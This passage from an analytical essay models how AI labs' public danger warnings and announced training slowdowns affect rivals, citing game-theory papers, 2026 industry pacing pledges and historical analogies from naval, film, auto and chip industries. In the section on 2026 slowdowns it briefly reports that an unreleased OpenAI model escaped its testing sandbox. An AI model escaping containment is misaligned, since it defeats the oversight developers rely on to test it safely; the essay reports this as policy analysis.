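| How often Birch accelerates after a warning | Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | Other laboratories that publish one | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory |
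|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 33% | 70% |
| 60.6% of the time | 18% | 28% | 60% |
| Always | 8% | 25% | 44% |

If Birch never accelerated, advanced laboratories would publish their findings freely, and Birch would do better to chase them. If it always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that chasing the rest would lose money. In equilibrium, Birch accelerates 60.6% of the time, and accelerating is as profitable for it as keeping to its plan. At that rate, a laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 publishes its finding if it is behind but hides the same finding if it is advanced.

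More generally, if *q* is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories, warnings lead to acceleration only when *q* is greater than *u*. The share of warnings that do so is then *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 100%, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q) u (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

and *K_H* and *K_L* are the losses of advanced and other laboratories. In the example *b*† is 6.6. If only half of all dangerous findings came from advanced laboratories, Birch would never accelerate after a warning. Competitors should therefore respond less to a danger that appears in weak and strong models alike than to one that only a very capable model could pose.

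### Why rewards can make warnings harmful

In the example, defenders who act on a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and Birch, the rival, raises it by 4 if it accelerates. Warnings therefore make an accident less likely overall as long as Birch accelerates after fewer than 75% of them.

Part of Ash's return, worth 0.75 in the example, comes from lowering the chance of an accident that would hurt Ash too. The rest is an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. The next table follows from Ding's formulas. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident would be 3.6%.

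| Outside reward | Total return | Share of dangerous findings published | Share of warnings after which Birch accelerates | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 21% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward, Ash has nothing to gain from a warning except a lower chance of an accident. It knows that Birch may accelerate, and that this would expose both of them to the same accident. It therefore publishes only if the defenders' work will reduce the risk by more than Birch is expected to add. Ding expresses this as

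L(σ − dx) ≥ k + Jx − s

where *L* is what Ash would lose in an accident, *σ* is the reduction in risk from the defenders' work, *d* is the increase if Birch accelerates, *J* is the business Ash would lose to a faster Birch, and *s* is the reward. If *s* is zero, the right-hand side is positive for any laboratory with a reporting cost, so *σ* has to be larger than *dx*.

A large enough reward removes this safeguard. Suppose the reward is 6.25 and a less advanced laboratory has a reporting cost of 1. Its warning will certainly make Birch accelerate, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point overall and reduces the laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25. The laboratory still has a net gain of 5, so it publishes.

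A small reward for warning can still reduce the risk. Ash ignores what an accident would cost everyone else, so without a reward it warns too rarely. The best reward in the example is 1.725. Warnings start to do more harm than good when the total return passes 4.95. If Ash had much more to lose from an accident, the best reward would be zero.

Doubling the return doubles both the number of warnings and the share that lead Birch to accelerate, so Birch accelerates four times as often. A government that paid for warnings could easily miss this harm, because in the first three rows of the table every warning is true and exactly 60% come from advanced laboratories. An official who checked only the published warnings would notice only that there were more of them.

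When returns are very low, the model also allows an outcome in which nobody warns, because Birch would assume that anyone who warned was advanced. Ding considers this outcome unstable because a less advanced laboratory has the most to gain from warning.

### Warning defenders in private

Suppose Ash can also report a danger to defenders confidentially. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and Ash's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but avoids the risk of losing 3 if Birch accelerates.

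If Birch still accelerated after 60.6% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, so Birch would stop responding to them, and advanced laboratories could safely warn publicly again. An advanced laboratory has no preference between public and private reporting when Birch accelerates after 8.3% of public warnings, since 8.3% of 3 is 0.25. About two thirds of the advanced laboratories that report a danger then do so publicly, and the rest privately.

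The share of dangerous findings that laboratories report also rises, from 18% to 31% for advanced laboratories and from 28% to 33% for others. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

This depends on Birch not finding out about the confidential reports, which would be hard to ensure because many of the organizations best able to repair software compete with AI developers or work closely with them. Anthropic's partners included Google, which owns Google DeepMind, and many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's draft warning had also leaked. A small government office might keep reports secret more reliably, but it would reach fewer defenders directly.

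### Warnings as marketing

Altman's remark about fear-based marketing matters even if all of Anthropic's evidence was sound. Ding counts publicity as an outside reward, so a laboratory whose warnings attract customers may publish some that increase the danger overall.

Warnings can plausibly attract customers. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction also advertises the technology's power. Anthropic's announcement included the prices partners would pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. OpenAI later combined caution with sales similarly. In September 2026, it said only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of its next model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

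*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects the idea that companies warn of catastrophe to promote themselves. Their leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

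This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But a sincere laboratory can still benefit from publicity, and Ding's safety guarantee requires that it doesn't. Anthropic's decision to speak therefore doesn't show that the warning reduced the overall risk. That depends on how many flaws defenders fixed because of the warning and whether any rival sped up, and only the number of fixes is likely to become public.

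### How well the model fits Mythos Preview

Ding assumes that Ash's lead can be challenged, as Anthropic's apparently could be in April 2026. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, and Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that a similar model was only weeks or months away. Researchers at AISLE, another security company, found that widely available models could already detect some of the same flaws.

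The assumption that a warning contains no performance figures fits this case much less well, because Anthropic published benchmark results along with its warning and said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks. It also released a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. OpenAI could see Anthropic's progress in the scores without having to infer it from the model's danger.

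Ding's numbers let us calculate what would happen if every warning revealed the sender's progress. At a return of 4, Birch would always chase advanced laboratories and never the others. Only 8% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding would publish it, compared with 33% of the others. Birch would accelerate after 37% of warnings instead of 60.6%, and accident risk would fall by 0.048 points, twice as much as before. Including performance figures in warnings would therefore make the average warning safer, but more of the laboratories whose findings matter most would stay silent.

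In this version of the model, an advanced laboratory has no reason to volunteer its scores. Anthropic did so anyway, which suggests that it either cared more about the effect on customers, investors and recruits than about the risk of speeding up OpenAI, or expected competitors to learn about its AI system regardless.

Ding also includes only one rival. Suppose instead that there were two identical rivals, deciding separately, and that the harm each did by accelerating added up. At a return of 4, each would accelerate after about 30% of warnings, for the same total as before, because accelerating more often would stop too many advanced laboratories from issuing warnings. Real competitors also watch each other, so one that sees another accelerate may follow. Ding also examines a rival whose cost of accelerating varies and is unknown to Ash. In that case, larger rewards still produce more warnings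 and more acceleration, although warnings also become a slightly stronger sign of progress.

### When rivals doubt the danger

In Ding's model, Birch never questions the danger because Ash's evidence is verifiable. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) instead studies two laboratories that may suspect each other of exaggerating. Each has a private system for detecting a coming catastrophe, and decides whether to share its evidence and whether to undertake a costly safety project. The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to start a joint safety effort.

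A laboratory can also damage its credibility by publishing only its most alarming evidence. Suppose Birch thinks there is an even chance that Ash's model is dangerous. Each of Ash's tests raises an alarm 50% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. If Ash names one test in advance and that test raises an alarm, Birch should put the chance of danger at 83%. If Birch knows that Ash ran ten tests and would publish any alarm, a published alarm should raise its estimate to only 61%, because ten tests of a safe model would produce at least one alarm 65% of the time.

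Even seeing a limited disaster for themselves might not make rivals more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such a disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race, and would speed it up if each developer thought itself safer than its rivals.

According to the early-warning model, a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Birch would probably need a model nearly as good as Ash's to verify Ash's evidence. A rival that close also has the most reason to accelerate, while one far behind has to take Ash's word for the danger. An outside body that tested both laboratories' models could make the evidence credible to either kind of rival, but it would have to keep the scores private to avoid revealing the gap between them.

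## Announcing a slowdown

A lab that fears what it is building can also slow down and say so publicly. Suppose one lab, Ash, announces that it will not train a larger model for six months. Its rival, Birch, might decide that it can wait too without falling behind, or it might use the six months to overtake Ash.

Ash could promise to wait, but Birch has reason to doubt a promise that doesn't bind Ash. Ash could instead stop training and let outsiders see that it has stopped, which is more convincing but leaves Ash behind if Birch keeps going. Or Ash could commit to stopping if Birch does. This protects Ash from stopping alone, but each laboratory then needs a way to check on the other. One of them also has to stop first, because if each promises only to stop once the other has, both can keep training without breaking their promises.

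### When each firm will stop only if the other does

Some AI lab leaders say they would welcome a mutual slowdown. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes these remarks and presents a model to explain the difficulty.

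In the model, two firms each develop a technology at the same steady speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. The risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and lasts until both firms have stopped, so a firm that stops alone still faces it.

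Suppose both firms have reached technology level *t* and one of them stops. The other gains nothing by continuing if

∂ log π(t, t) / ∂(own technology) ≤ λ(t)

The left side is the rate at which further progress would raise the firm's profits, π, and λ is the rate of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises profits at a rate of 30% a year because the product improves, and another 50% because the firm takes business from an equally advanced rival. The disaster rate starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year, so after 3.5 years it reaches 80%, matching the combined rate of profit growth. If the firms could not take business from each other, both would stop after one year.

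When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past 3.5 years. Ash can stop there because it knows that Birch will notice and then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this limit holds in every equilibrium, and the argument extends to more than two firms. The argument requires each firm to know that the others are weighing the same risks sensibly, but no firm has to believe another's promise.

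Below the ceiling, one developer's visible stop doesn't lead the other to stop. If Ash stopped after two years, Birch would continue, because the extra profit would still outweigh the danger. An announced slowdown can therefore fail even if everyone believes it.

Rivals that see little danger may not want a mutual pause. In the discussion under *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the author notes that if the benefit of winning is larger than the harm of losing, and disaster is very unlikely, both sides prefer racing to pausing together. Suppose that, for each laboratory, winning is worth 100, losing −60, a disaster −1,000 and a joint pause 0. If each is equally likely to win, a race that ends safely is worth 20 on average, so both prefer racing to a pause unless they put the chance of disaster above about 2%.

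### How slow news makes each firm want to stop second

Now suppose there is a detection lag of random length before Birch learns that Ash has stopped. The next table uses another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, treating their unit of time as a year. Ash and Birch each earn $1 billion a year, and the technology has become so dangerous that disaster would come after one year on average if development continued. The amounts are Ash's expected future profits in billions of dollars, discounted at 10% a year.

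| What happens | Average lag of two years | Average lag of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Birch stops now, and Ash stops when it finds out | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Ash stops now, and Birch stops when it finds out | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ash stops now, and Birch never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both firms do best if they stop together. Otherwise, each firm would rather stop second than first, because its technology keeps improving while its rival's stands still. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides want to stop but each hopes the other will stop first.

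Such a contest is short when news travels fast. With an average lag of one month, stopping second is worth about $0.5 billion more than stopping first, but each month in which both continue costs each firm about $0.6 billion, so neither should hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the average time by which the firms overshoot the ceiling is at most on the order of the lag.

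If news travels very slowly, a firm that stops gains so little from its rival's eventual response that racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In this example, that would take an average lag of more than 15 years. So a lag of a few years would not keep two firms from stopping if each were certain to follow the other, but it is a much greater obstacle when they doubt that the other will follow.

### When a rival may never stop

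Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it learns. In practice, such a firm might believe the technology is safe. How much trust Ash needs then depends on whether the two firms are supposed to stop together or Ash has to stop first.

Take the two-year lag, and suppose Ash and Birch both expect to stop today. If Birch does stop, Ash earns $4.5 billion more by stopping too than by continuing until it has confirmation. If Birch never stops, Ash loses $0.4 billion by stopping. Ash should therefore stop if it sees at least a 9% chance that Birch is willing to. If Ash has to go first, it gains only $2.1 billion when Birch follows, so it needs a chance of at least 17%. The same formulas give these thresholds for other lags:

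| Average detection lag | Chance that Birch is willing to stop, needed to stop together | Chance needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8% | 24% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

With a two-year lag, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. If they put that chance below 9%, both firms race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, two willing firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17%, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does better to stop first, so endless racing becomes unlikely. If each firm puts the chance at 50%, two willing firms race forever at most 4% of the time.

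Faster detection lowers the threshold for stopping first but raises the threshold for stopping together. The other firm can respond sooner to a firm that stops first, but each firm also loses less by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Suppose Ash and Birch each see an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. With a three-year detection lag, they can stop together. With a one-year lag, each would rather wait for confirmation, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls to about six months. Halving a long lag could therefore make a race worse, even though a further cut would help.

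These thresholds are low because disaster is so close in the example. If the rate of disaster were 60% a year instead of 100%, the threshold for stopping first with a six-month lag would rise from 8% to 19%. A laboratory that sees less danger therefore needs more trust before it will stop first.

### What a published plan adds

A laboratory can announce a stop immediately, but the announcement may be untrue. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that news of a stop may arrive late but is never false. A roadmap therefore shortens the detection lag only if someone can check it. Suppose Ash says on March 1 that it has stopped training. If inspectors with access to its computers confirm this by March 15, Birch has reliable news within two weeks. If Birch can only wait to see whether Ash releases another model, it may need nine months, as it would have without the announcement.

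An announcement may help both laboratories settle on a date to stop, even if nobody can check it. With a two-year lag and a 12% chance that each laboratory is willing to stop, they could either stop together or race forever. If Ash proposes March 1 and Birch agrees, each has more reason to expect the other to stop that day. An unwilling laboratory could also agree to the date, but the 12% figure already accounts for unwilling laboratories, so a willing one should still stop.

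An announcement can also change a rival's estimate of whether a laboratory is willing to stop. Suppose Birch puts the chance that Ash is willing at 8%, and thinks a willing laboratory is three times as likely as an unwilling one to announce a costly delay. If Ash announces one, Birch should raise its estimate to 21%, which is enough for Birch to stop first with a two-year lag. If unwilling laboratories would announce the same delay just as often, perhaps to please regulators or because they lacked chips, Birch's estimate should stay at 8%.

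### Germany's published naval schedule

Before the First World War, Germany published a naval building plan that Britain could not fully verify. German law fixed the size of the fleet and the years in which new ships would replace old ones. An amendment in 1908 set the pace at four large warships a year until 1911 and two a year after that.

In the winter of 1908–09, the British Admiralty learned that German shipyards had received contracts for some ships months early, and it suspected that manufacturers were stockpiling parts for guns and turrets. Germany's government said it would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts, the most powerful type of warship, by the end of 1912. In March 1909, British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912. Some ministers had wanted to order four dreadnoughts in 1909, but Britain ordered eight. In the spring of 1912, Germany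 had nine in service.

Anyone near a shipyard could see a hull, but guns and turrets took a long time to make, and factories could build them out of sight. Germany might therefore have gained many months before Britain could be sure that Germany was ahead of schedule. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed that each country's naval attachés visit the other's shipyards to check progress, but the two governments never agreed to this. The early contracts looked like cheating because they came ahead of the published schedule, but the schedule gave Britain no way to find out how far any cheating went.

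The case is not a clean test because Britain had other reasons to build. The opposition and much of the press were already campaigning for eight ships, and ministers justified the last four partly by Austrian and Italian building plans. The German schedule also called for steady growth, so Britain had reason to respond even if Germany kept to it exactly.

In 1912 Winston Churchill, who then ran the Admiralty, proposed a conditional stop. If Germany built none of the three large ships he expected it to begin in 1913, Britain would build none of its five. Germany did not accept. Checking compliance would have been fairly easy, since it is hard to hide a large ship under construction for a year. Germany's leaders apparently did not want a mutual stop on those terms, and better verification would not have changed that.

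### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools could shorten the detection lag if they let one laboratory or country verify that another had slowed down.

OpenAI had a more immediate reason to slow down. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was testing it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. The idea resembled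 a conditional commitment, but it had no date and no test of whether rivals had complied. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, so rivals could not easily tell how much of its restraint came from caution.

Amodei then publicly asked the industry to slow down, and rivals answered quickly. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that within a day Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Altman later said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

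Altman matched the commitment to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic's version gives them desks, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. This access does not slow development by itself, but evaluators inside both companies could notice a training run that satellites would not reveal. If they could report it promptly, a later promise to stop would be much easier to believe. Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety.

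On November 30, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

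Rivals learned of the delay partway through it, and they could not see from outside that a training run had not started. Training was due to begin in January, so they had only weeks to respond with a delay of their own. Amodei did not make the delay conditional on what rivals did.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors. He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A rival would find the 14-day promise even harder to check than the training delay, because it concerns what employees do with a model inside the company.

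A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for shared safety standards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the essay as echoing Amodei's concerns but reports no matching delay. Some of OpenAI's response may already have been under way. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) notes that the company had published a new safety framework on November 18, and that its chief scientist had proposed a common measure of AI capability on November 22.

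Amodei expects a good example to spread through markets, especially the market for staff. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race. Rivals can copy both the responsible practices and the racing. So far they have copied the evaluators and the language of pacing more readily than the delay, although less than a week had passed by December 5.

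### How much a six-week delay changes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

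A 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic repeated it with every new model. Lifland expects the repeated waits to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little during each wait, because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

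Critics find the promise far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. Häggström assumes there might be six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

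Others worry that a public delay gives rivals a chance to catch up. InfoQ writes that a company may get ahead of its safety work if it keeps its pace, but may lose its lead if it slows down alone. It quotes a user who replied to Amodei's announcement by hoping that Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI. Angry comments are weak evidence of what most customers will do, but Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges to slow down unsettled some of the start-ups that buy their models. A delay matters to a start-up that is planning a product around next year's models.

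The delay could also make the race closer. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay that carried through to release would halve its lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower gap leads both sides to drop more safety work when they know each other's capabilities. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay sets back progress towards dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it can't help a rival catch up much in that race. The commercial risk is larger, since customers would still notice a model that arrived six weeks late.

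A delay of a few days could still be useful if it convinced rivals that Anthropic would stop for longer when they did. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than making an announcement. But Anthropic delayed to fix specific alignment and security problems, and a laboratory determined to win might also delay to protect its model from theft. Rivals therefore have limited reason to infer that Anthropic would accept a long pause.

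Lifland recommends a much stronger signal. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not cover such a plan, because firms in the model can never restart once they stop. A country that can restart loses less by stopping first, but China would have to keep checking whether American companies had resumed.

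## Shared timetables and coordination between competitors

When Amodei called for a slowdown, he also asked for an antitrust waiver, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break the law even if they mean well. Public plans can produce a similar result without any agreement. Suppose two laboratories, Ash and Birch, each release one model a year and earn $100 million a year. If Ash switches to two releases a year, it earns $130 million a year until Birch does the same, after which competition reduces each laboratory's earnings to $80 million a year. Over five years, Ash gains $50 million by speeding up if Birch responds after three years, but loses $50 million if Birch responds after one. A roadmap that reveals Ash's change of pace early lets Birch respond sooner, which can make speeding up unprofitable and keep both laboratories at one model a year.

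When developers use each other's published roadmaps to slow down together without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Customers lose because they wait longer for better models, but everyone else may gain if the models are dangerous. Competition law is mainly about harm to customers, so regulators may want to break up coordination that slows the race.

Rivals that read each other's plans don't always slow down together. They may only avoid each other's release dates, which moves releases by a few weeks but doesn't change how much they invest. Or they may match each other's pace, which can mean speeding up.

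### Film studios that avoid each other's weekends

Film studios compete mainly on release dates, because ticket prices hardly vary and an average film earns almost 40% of its box-office revenue in its first week. They announce dates months ahead, partly to deter rivals from choosing the same ones. The economist Brian Viard gives the example of *Warcraft*, which Universal had scheduled for a weekend in December 2015. Lucasfilm then announced a new *Star Wars* film for the same weekend, and a little over three weeks later Universal moved *Warcraft* to the following March.

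Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, collected the announced dates of almost 1,900 films that opened across the United States between 1985 and 1999. Studios announced a specific date about five months before release on average, and about six months before for the biggest films. More than 60% of films changed dates at least once, usually by a month or less. Studios moved films earlier about as often as later. Production delays would mostly push films back, so Einav infers that most changes were strategic.

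Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, estimated a model in which studios choose their dates in turn, and found that despite this maneuvering, releases were too clustered around big holiday weekends. Studios would have earned more by shifting some holiday releases by a week or two. The 2002 draft suggests that they crowded into the same weekends because they treated all of the seasonal variation in ticket sales as demand, when about half of it came from the quality of the films on offer.

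Announcing a release date partly commits a film studio to it. Morozov (2015), in *The Role of Commitment in the U.S. Movie Industry*, found that studios often kept an announced date when another would have brought in more revenue. A studio that moves a film may have to rebook advertising and renegotiate with theaters. Films announced early also earned more, but studios tended to announce their stronger films earlier, so the early announcements may not have caused the higher earnings.

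If a developer moves a launch from September 10 to September 30 to avoid a rival's launch, its engineers have not slowed down, so the 20-day delay isn't evidence of a slower race. AI developers also have less reason than film studios to avoid each other's launch dates, since AI assistants have kept gaining users even as rivals launched theirs.

### Carmakers and paper mills that respond to announced plans

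Before 1965, the trade journal *Ward's Automotive Reports* began publishing how many cars each big American manufacturer planned to build in a given month, up to six months ahead, with revisions until that month ended. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) compared nearly 7,000 of these plans with actual production at General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and American Motors between 1965 and 1995.

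They began with two predictions. If Ford plans to build more cars because it has seen signs of strong demand, GM should take that as good news about the market and build more too. If Ford plans to build more because its own costs have fallen, GM should expect a tougher competitor and build fewer.

Ford and GM moved in the same direction. When Ford's first plan for a month was 1,000 cars higher, GM raised its next plan by 196 cars. Since GM was about twice Ford's size, a 10% increase at Ford went with an increase of about 1% at GM. Ford also built 86 more cars when GM's plan a month ahead was 1,000 cars higher. GM and Chrysler showed no clear response to each other.

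Strikes had the opposite effect. A strike that cut Ford's output by 100,000 cars led GM to build about 33,000 more, because the strike was a sign of trouble at Ford and not of lower demand for cars.

Doyle and Snyder conclude that a carmaker could not have scared its rivals into cutting production by exaggerating its plans, because the rivals would have built more in response. Even so, production averaged about 9% below plans announced at least 40 days ahead.

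Doyle and Snyder's study is good evidence that announced plans predict what rivals do next, but weaker evidence that they cause it. If GM and Ford both hear that demand is rising, and GM updates its plan a week before Ford does, Ford will seem to be following GM even if both are only reacting to the news. Doyle and Snyder reply that the responses run both ways, so no single firm was always quicker. But if GM heard some news first and Ford heard other news first, each would still seem to follow the other.

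The study also cannot rule out collusion, because carmakers secretly maximizing their joint profit would also build more after good news about demand. In *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*, Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues use 31 years of monthly production forecasts from the same industry and interpret the sharing as part of tacit collusion. In their model, colluding firms share more when demand is low and when they take a longer view. They report that carmakers did issue fewer forecasts, and for shorter periods ahead, when the companies were more focused on short-term profit.

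The difference between plans and strikes helps in judging an AI laboratory's announced delay. If Ash postpones a model because it has found a danger that Birch's model probably shares, Birch has a reason to wait as well. If Ash is fixing a fault in its own security, Birch may respond as GM did to a strike at Ford and use the time to take customers. Anthropic's six-week delay was meant to fix its own model's alignment and security, so rivals could see it as a reason to wait or as a chance to take customers.

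*Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) examined announced expansions in eleven segments of the North American industry. Firms were more likely to abandon an announced project if rivals then announced unexpected projects.

By the estimates in the Christensen and Caves supplement, each unexpected project announcement multiplied another project's odds of abandonment by about 1.25, or by about 1.6 if the two were in the same region. A 10% chance of abandonment would rise to about 12% after one such announcement, or 15% if the new project was nearby. The odds of abandonment were about 30 times as high for projects announced without a date, probably because firms that name a date are already more serious about building. A firm's record of completing earlier projects had no clear effect.

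These figures are averages across segments that responded differently. Unexpected announcements led to abandonment only in segments with many competitors. In segments that a few firms dominated, such announcements made a firm more likely to finish what it had announced. Frontier AI has few developers, so the concentrated segments are the better comparison, and they suggest that Ash's new data center would make Birch more determined to complete its own. The comparison is loose, though, because a paper mill makes a standard product, and a firm that abandons a mill doesn't lose its place in a technology race.

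### Chipmakers that beat their own timetable

Computer-chip manufacturers had a shared timetable that was meant to help them all. In the early 1990s, the American industry began to publish a roadmap of the manufacturing technology it would need over the next 15 years, so that everyone would know what to prepare and when. Making a new generation of chips takes new lenses, chemicals and measuring tools from dozens of suppliers, and a machine is of little use if the rest of the production line isn't ready.

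Each chip generation had a label in nanometers (billionths of a meter), with smaller numbers for finer circuits. The 1994 edition of the semiconductor roadmap assumed a new generation every three years, but leading manufacturers were soon well ahead of that schedule.

| Generation | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Leading manufacturers in production |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometers | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometers | 2001 | 1999 |
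| 130 nanometers | 2004 | 2001 |

Later editions repeatedly moved the expected date for the 130-nanometer generation earlier, from 2004 to 2003 in the 1997 edition, to 2002 in the 1999 edition, and finally to 2001. Each edition also forecast that the industry would return to a slower cycle, but for several years it didn't.

A published date can easily speed up the race. If every manufacturer expects its competitors to have the new technology in 2001, each has a reason to aim for 2000, and the next edition of the roadmap then adopts the earlier date. Firms in a preemption race also try to beat each other's dates, but here they wrote the starting date together.

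It is much less certain that trying to beat the roadmap shortened the cycle. The economist Dale Jorgenson attributed the change to stronger competition between chipmakers, which could have occurred without a roadmap. Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, worked to speed up the cycle, and the economist Kenneth Flamm has argued that such coordination helped. The roadmap may also have made faster progress possible by getting suppliers ready at the same time, even if nobody was trying to beat it. There was no chip industry without a roadmap to use as a comparison. The dates do show that the common timetable did not stop the leading firms from moving ahead of it, and no firm had promised to wait.

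More recently, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced its own faster timetable. It had introduced new data center designs about every two years, but an investor presentation in October 2023 showed a yearly schedule. On June 2, 2024, at a trade show in Taipei, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, named new chips for each year up to 2027. The next day, at the same show, Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's competitor AMD, also announced a yearly schedule, with chips for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

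AMD can't have redesigned its plans overnight, so Huang's speech did not cause the change. The October presentation might have, since AMD had almost eight months to react to it. But demand for AI chips had risen sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and both companies' customers wanted better hardware as soon as possible, so AMD might have sped up even if Nvidia had kept its plans secret. We would need AMD's internal schedules from before October 2023 to tell which explanation is right.

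A new product every year doesn't necessarily mean the technology advances every year, either. The first chips on the new schedules, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, were largely the previous designs with more and faster memory. AMD did release a new design in June 2025, so its schedule involved more than new product names. This is a plausible example of firms matching each other's faster schedules, but the evidence is only suggestive.

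### When a public announcement looks like an agreement

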